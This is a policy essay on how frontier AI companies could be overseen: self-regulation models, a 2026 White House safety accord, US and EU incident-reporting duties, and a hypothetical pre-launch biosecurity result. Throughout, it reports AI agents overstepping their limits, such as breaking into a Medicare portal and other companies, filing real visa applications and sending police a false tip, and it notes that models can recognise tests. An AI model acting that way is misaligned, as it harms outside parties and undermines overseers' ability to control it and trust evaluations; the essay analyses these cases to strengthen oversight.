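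The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It suggested that having so few developers could allow more direct and tailored oversight. INPO's private meeting was effective with 26 chief executives, and an equivalent meeting for AI would need far fewer.

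Peer inspection would be harder to copy. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gave three reasons why INPO did not suit oil drilling, and they also apply to AI. The technology varies between companies, collective action by executives raises antitrust concerns, and companies worry about exposing proprietary information. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would see the training methods the companies compete on. AI inspectors would therefore have to come from outside the developers, as METR's do. They would be less likely to leak secrets to a rival, but they would not run the same kind of system every day, as INPO's borrowed engineers do.

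Outside inspection matters because organisations often overrate their own compliance, even when the law requires them to comply. Mitch and colleagues report that the US health department relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of its patient-data rules. When it began auditing organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and in 2019 auditors found some without multifactor authentication, an ordinary second check at login. Inspectors also have to check the right things, as the poor results of Responsible Care's certification show. At an AI company, they would have to check what the models do and how well the safeguards work, as well as whether the company followed its framework.

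Frontier AI has no settled measure of safety. INPO can track emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses, and King and Lenox could count pounds of toxic chemicals. AI companies choose many of their own tests, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Without a common measure, an industry body could not tell whether its members were improving, and an insurer could not easily set a premium. Responsible Care's failure came to light because the government made members and non-members report the same figures. An AI scheme that lacked such reports could fail in the same way for years without anyone being able to prove it.

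Frontier AI also changes much faster than a power plant. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suits reactors that run for decades, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Inspectors would have to follow a model through development and inspect it again after every important change. Otherwise they could miss such changes, as the FAA's engineers did when they assessed a weaker version of Boeing's MCAS than the one that flew. Google ran a similar risk when it said that evaluations of an earlier model still applied to its updated Gemini 3 Deep Think.

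An industry body also needs a penalty that its members fear. Expulsion from FINRA bars a brokerage from doing business with the public, while expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would do little more than embarrass OpenAI or Google. The American electricity industry's own standards body could not make every company follow its voluntary reliability rules, so it asked Congress for the power to enforce them. It got that power in 2005, two years after the country's largest blackout. Mitch and colleagues expect that companies would have little incentive to join a voluntary certification scheme for AI security, and that the scheme might set lenient standards to attract members. They had too little data on security outcomes to say which kind of scheme works best.

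Without a regulator behind it, a voluntary scheme can also become a reason to do nothing. After political opposition blocked rules on coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, American utilities followed a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Andrew King, who led the Responsible Care study with Lenox, writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

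That threat has to be believable. The NRC could close Peach Bottom because it already had the legal power and its own inspectors. CAISI has some of the expertise, but if it found that a new model was dangerous, it could only ask the developer to wait. The Commerce Department could try export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but Congress did not design them to judge whether a model is safe.

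## How much authority to give companies, and what law to put behind it

Congress could give CAISI the power to hold back a dangerous model, give that power to someone else, or leave the decision with the companies. It has at least five options, and each leaves companies in charge of some tasks and takes others away from them.

### Five arrangements

Companies have the least authority when they only supply information. The law tells them what to report, and officials write the rules, test the models and decide on releases. A company's conflict of interest does less damage here, because the company can slant the facts but has no say in the rules. The arrangement fails if officials misunderstand the reports, or if the reports are late and incomplete. An early sign of failure is that officials hear of an accident from someone other than the developer, or weeks after the developer knew.

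Two AI companies have already been slow to disclose breaches by their systems. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then sent the news to a general public inbox. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

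Companies gain authority if they draft the rules and officials decide whether to adopt them. A biosecurity team at OpenAI or Google knows which laboratory tasks would reveal a dangerous model, while the official who can reject the team's draft is accountable to the public for the result. California's SB 53 doesn't go this far, because no official approves a company's framework. An office without its own experts may approve whatever it receives. If an agency reviews 30 company thresholds in two years and tightens none of them, either all 30 were strict enough or the agency couldn't identify the weak ones.

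Under a licensing system for private evaluators, a developer can launch a model only after a licensed evaluator has passed it. The government then needs to hire only enough experts to supervise the evaluators, and different evaluators can try different methods. But evaluators that compete for developers' business may become lenient. The licensing agency should worry if developers leave an evaluator soon after it fails a model. It could also give every evaluator the same model with a hidden fault and withdraw the licences of those that miss it.

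A supervised industry body has even more power, because it writes the rules as well as checking compliance. FINRA does this for American brokers, and a public agency can overrule it. Such a body could pay its staff well and revise a test in weeks. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let AI companies set one up for safety and security standards. The largest members might write rules that suit themselves while the supervising agency stops paying attention. Signs of this would be that the body has punished only its small members and the agency has never rejected a rule.

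Companies have the most authority when they regulate themselves. Self-regulation needs no vote in Congress and gives a hostile official no new power to abuse. It fails when a rule becomes expensive to follow. Several developers have already shown both early signs of this failure, publishing safety reports late and announcing new exceptions just before a launch. The United States still relies mainly on self-regulation.

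### The White House accord

The agreement of 29 September 2026 bears the title *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it alongside President Trump, as did Elon Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch that day, but Microsoft is not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control and audit:

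1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
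4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's structure closely resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, but it lacks the law behind those checks. For accounts, American law requires an independent committee, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false figures can go to prison.

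Every report in the four layers goes to the company's own board, so the committee's independence depends on who elects the directors. At Meta, that is Zuckerberg. The layers require a company to fix the problems it finds, but they do not set a level of danger at which it must hold back a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that ignored it would therefore mainly risk its reputation and the president's anger. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu), while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump seemed to think existing law was enough, saying the country already had regulation "with the Department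 of Justice, the FBI, all of that" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

The accord has since gained a small legal role. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI, and cited the accord on internal controls. Prosecutors may ask what a company's AI had permission to do, how the company tracked the risks and how managers learned of incidents. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance creates no new obligations. But a company under investigation for another offence would now do better if it could show that its controls worked. The guidance warns that telling an AI system to "follow the law" does not prove that a company's controls are effective.

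### What the government has done since

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would sit on it. The Super Intelligence Force, which began work in October, is a task force of government officials. Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic.

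The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Clayton and the national cyber director took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took charge of a system for reporting incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

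By early December the accord had led to meetings, guidance and work on shared standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators, but Anthropic had promised this before the accord. The end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors will be outsiders' first chance to see whether a signatory has kept its word.

### What American law can still do

The most forceful federal step came on 9 October, when the task force's leaders said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Anthropic had just told the government about a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 applications over several months. The department processed none of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic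 breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders' statement left the penalties unclear.

No federal law clearly requires such reports, according to Fischer and Presta. The demand therefore works only as long as companies want to stay on good terms with the administration. They have strong reasons to want that after what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, but a government that relies on companies' fear of angering it may treat a friendly company more gently than a critic.

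Three agencies, including NIST and the National Security Agency, then published voluntary practices that define what companies should report. A *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. It counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The visa applications look like a control incident. They would not be one if a criminal had tricked the model into filing them, because an outsider would have directed the model.

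These definitions are useful because near-misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. But a frank report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence of what a company knew and when, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force seems to have accepted this. In mid-November it advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, for at least 12 months, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Protecting companies that report makes sense if staying silent is risky for them. At present, silence usually has no consequences for a company unless somebody finds out, so the advice removes one reason to hide an incident without adding a reason to disclose it.

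Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, and it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices under existing law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. But its power to punish deception depends on what a company has told the public, so a developer that promises little has less to fear than one that promises a lot and falls short. Ferguson also helps lead the task force that has advised agencies to be lenient with companies that report.

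Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases. The main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and when an AI agent breaks in unprompted, there may be no person who intended it. According to the Justice Department's memo, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, though wilful blindness might.

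Most of the actual reporting duties come from the states and the EU:

| Source of the duty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Begins in 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Begins in 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force |
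| Super Intelligence Force | "Immediately" | Demanded since 9 October, with no stated penalty |

The three states use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. A deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days will make no difference for incidents that companies do not have to report.

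CAISI's testing agreements apply earlier, before anything has gone wrong. They let government scientists test a model before customers can use it, and those scientists may notice a danger the developer missed. If CAISI warns a company about a danger, the company will also find it harder to claim ignorance later. But a developer can decline to sign an agreement, and one that has signed can still release a model against CAISI's advice. The agreements are therefore least effective with careless companies, which are the ones a government most needs to test.

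### Binding duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful models. Article 55 requires the latter to evaluate their models, reduce any serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A company that gives the office misleading answers risks a fine under the Act. The Commission can also test a model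 itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, which no American safety agency can do.

European fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The developer in the earlier example could gain $2 billion by breaking a promise and lose $5 billion if caught. A $1.5 billion fine would reduce the chance of detection needed to deter that developer from 40% to about 31%. Even the European fine would therefore mainly supplement the commercial losses.

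These powers are now facing their first test. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and that formal cases could open that month.

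The Commission might lose a legal dispute with OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, and the office found the disclosure insufficient, but lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it at all. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. Commission guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, so a company may still be the only one to examine its own failure.

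So far, Europe's advantage comes more from its power to ask questions than from its definition of an incident. Californian officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell outside their reporting law. European officials had a similar doubt about whether their law covered it, but they could still ask for more information and prepare a case.

### The legitimacy objection

Even an AI company with excellent tests, honest managers and no rivals would be deciding how much risk other people must bear, although those people did not choose its managers and cannot dismiss them. Better audits can show that a company decides well, but they do not give it the right to decide, just as proof of a surgeon's skill does not replace the patient's consent.

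An AI company's failure often hurts people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Its defenders can answer that customers may leave and shareholders may sell, but these people can do neither. The Philadelphia police never agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests, yet in July one of its models sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

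An elected president chose to let AI companies police themselves, and voters can hold him responsible for that choice, which gives the arrangement some legitimacy. But when a government hands a public task to a private company, it usually sets the terms and can take the task back. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration can withdraw Boeing's authority to approve its own work. The accord gives no official a comparable power over OpenAI or Meta.

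An American law would still leave people in other countries without a say. Australians had no vote on the rules for the OpenAI agent that broke into their Medicare portal, and they would have no vote on that law either. Their government can regulate what OpenAI sells in Australia but has little control over tests the company runs elsewhere. International agreements could narrow this gap, and so could simply requiring companies to warn an affected government at once.

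Many Americans doubt that AI companies are careful enough. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from 17 to 20 September 2026 and reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. Some of this worry may fade, since the poll followed a summer of alarming incidents. The poll also does not show that people would rather have officials decide. Greater public trust in the companies would not settle whether their authority is legitimate, because the public cannot vote them out.

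The companies' power is also growing in areas other than safety. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how AI companies have begun to choose how the public should share in their wealth. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX. These gifts may do a lot of good, but the donors decide what counts as good. If the money were raised through a tax, elected representatives would decide that instead.

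### Whether governments would do better

Officials can also be unskilled, abusive or captured by the companies they oversee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and other AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors. Sam Altman has floated giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, which would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in December. The government would then lose money whenever its safety office delayed an OpenAI model.

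The government's lack of skill is just as real a problem while CAISI is small and has no leader. If Judge Lin was right that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, the government has already abused its power. An official with unlimited power to block models could use it against any company that fell out of favour.

These are good reasons to limit officials' power, but weaker reasons to give companies authority. If a company can influence a regulator's decision through donations, letting the company decide would give it the same influence without the donations. A company that also lacks experts on a danger is no better placed than the agency to judge it. And a court can overturn an official's order, as Lin did, but people outside a company usually can't appeal its decision to launch.

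But courts and elections are slow. Lin suspended most of the government's measures after about a month, but her final ruling took six months. A power to block a model should therefore expire quickly unless a judge extends it. It would also help to separate testing from the decision to block, so that testers do not depend on the deciding official or the company for their jobs. A fixed fee on all large developers could pay for the tests, making it harder for a company or a president to cut off the testers' funding.

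### A dangerous result a week before launch

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of arrangement matters. Seven days before launching a model, a company's biosecurity team gets the result of a small trial. Twelve novices worked with the model and twelve without it on a laboratory task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Four of the novices with the model succeeded, and none of the others did. If the model made no difference, there would still be about a 1 in 21 chance that all four successes came from the group using it. The result is worrying but not conclusive, and a larger trial would take a month.

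| Arrangement | Who learns of the result | Who decides on the launch | If the company stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only supply information | The regulator, within a legal deadline | The regulator | The company faces a penalty if the regulator's tests or a whistleblower expose it |
| Companies draft, officials decide | The regulator, if the approved rules cover such trials | The regulator | The company has broken a rule it helped to write |
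| Licensed private evaluators | The evaluator, then the licensing agency | The evaluator, by granting or refusing a pass | The evaluator may find the danger in its own tests |
| Supervised industry body | The body's inspectors | The body, unless the public agency overrules it | The body can fine or expel the company |
| Companies police themselves | The company's staff, and perhaps its auditor and board | The management | Probably nothing, unless somebody talks |

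The last row comes closest to what would happen in the United States today. The company would probably not have to report the trial as an incident under SB 53, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not escaped control. The federal definition of a control incident would not cover it either, since the model did what the novices asked. A lawyer could argue that the trial also falls outside the task force's October demand, which concerns "incidents involving their models".

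SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk when it launches a new frontier model. If the company left out the 24-person trial, California might argue that the summary was misleading and seek up to $1 million, but customers would already have the model by then. The managers could reply that they had honestly considered the trial too small to mean much, and the law's exception for good faith might protect them.

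CAISI might discover the danger itself if the company had given it the model under a testing agreement. It could ask the company to wait for the larger trial, and many companies would agree. Kinnard reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord. But if the company refused, CAISI could not stop the launch. Other officials could try export controls or go to court, but they would have a week to prepare and would be relying on a result that might be due to chance.

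If the company also planned to sell the model in Europe, Article 55 would require it to assess and reduce the risk, and hiding the trial could lead to a fine of up to 3% of its sales. The Commission could in principle order it to withdraw the model, but is unlikely to decide within a week. The AI Office was investigating the hacking incidents in mid-October and was still assessing the companies' replies more than seven weeks later.

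A fairly short law could change this outcome without putting officials in charge of every launch. It would require a developer to report, within 72 hours, any test result that meant it could no longer rule out a severe danger. A public office could then order a 30-day pause, which would end automatically unless a court extended it. In the example, 30 days is about long enough to run the larger trial. The company would lose a month if the effect turned out to be chance, but if it was real, the office would have much better evidence to show a judge. Penalties for failing to report would rise with a company's revenue, and a company that reported promptly would get the protection that the task force now offers unconditionally.

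The companies would keep a good deal of authority under such a law. Their scientists would design many of the tests and propose the thresholds, and most models would go on sale without a government order. But when one of a company's own results raised a serious doubt, the company could no longer decide alone what to do.

The law would still depend on somebody finding out about a result that a company hid. Staff in any job would need protection if they reported it to the state, and SB 53 does not protect all of them. Outside evaluators would need a legal duty to tell the government as well as the company's board. Otherwise, an evaluator working inside the company could warn the board about a trial's results, and the company could still release the model the following week without the government knowing.
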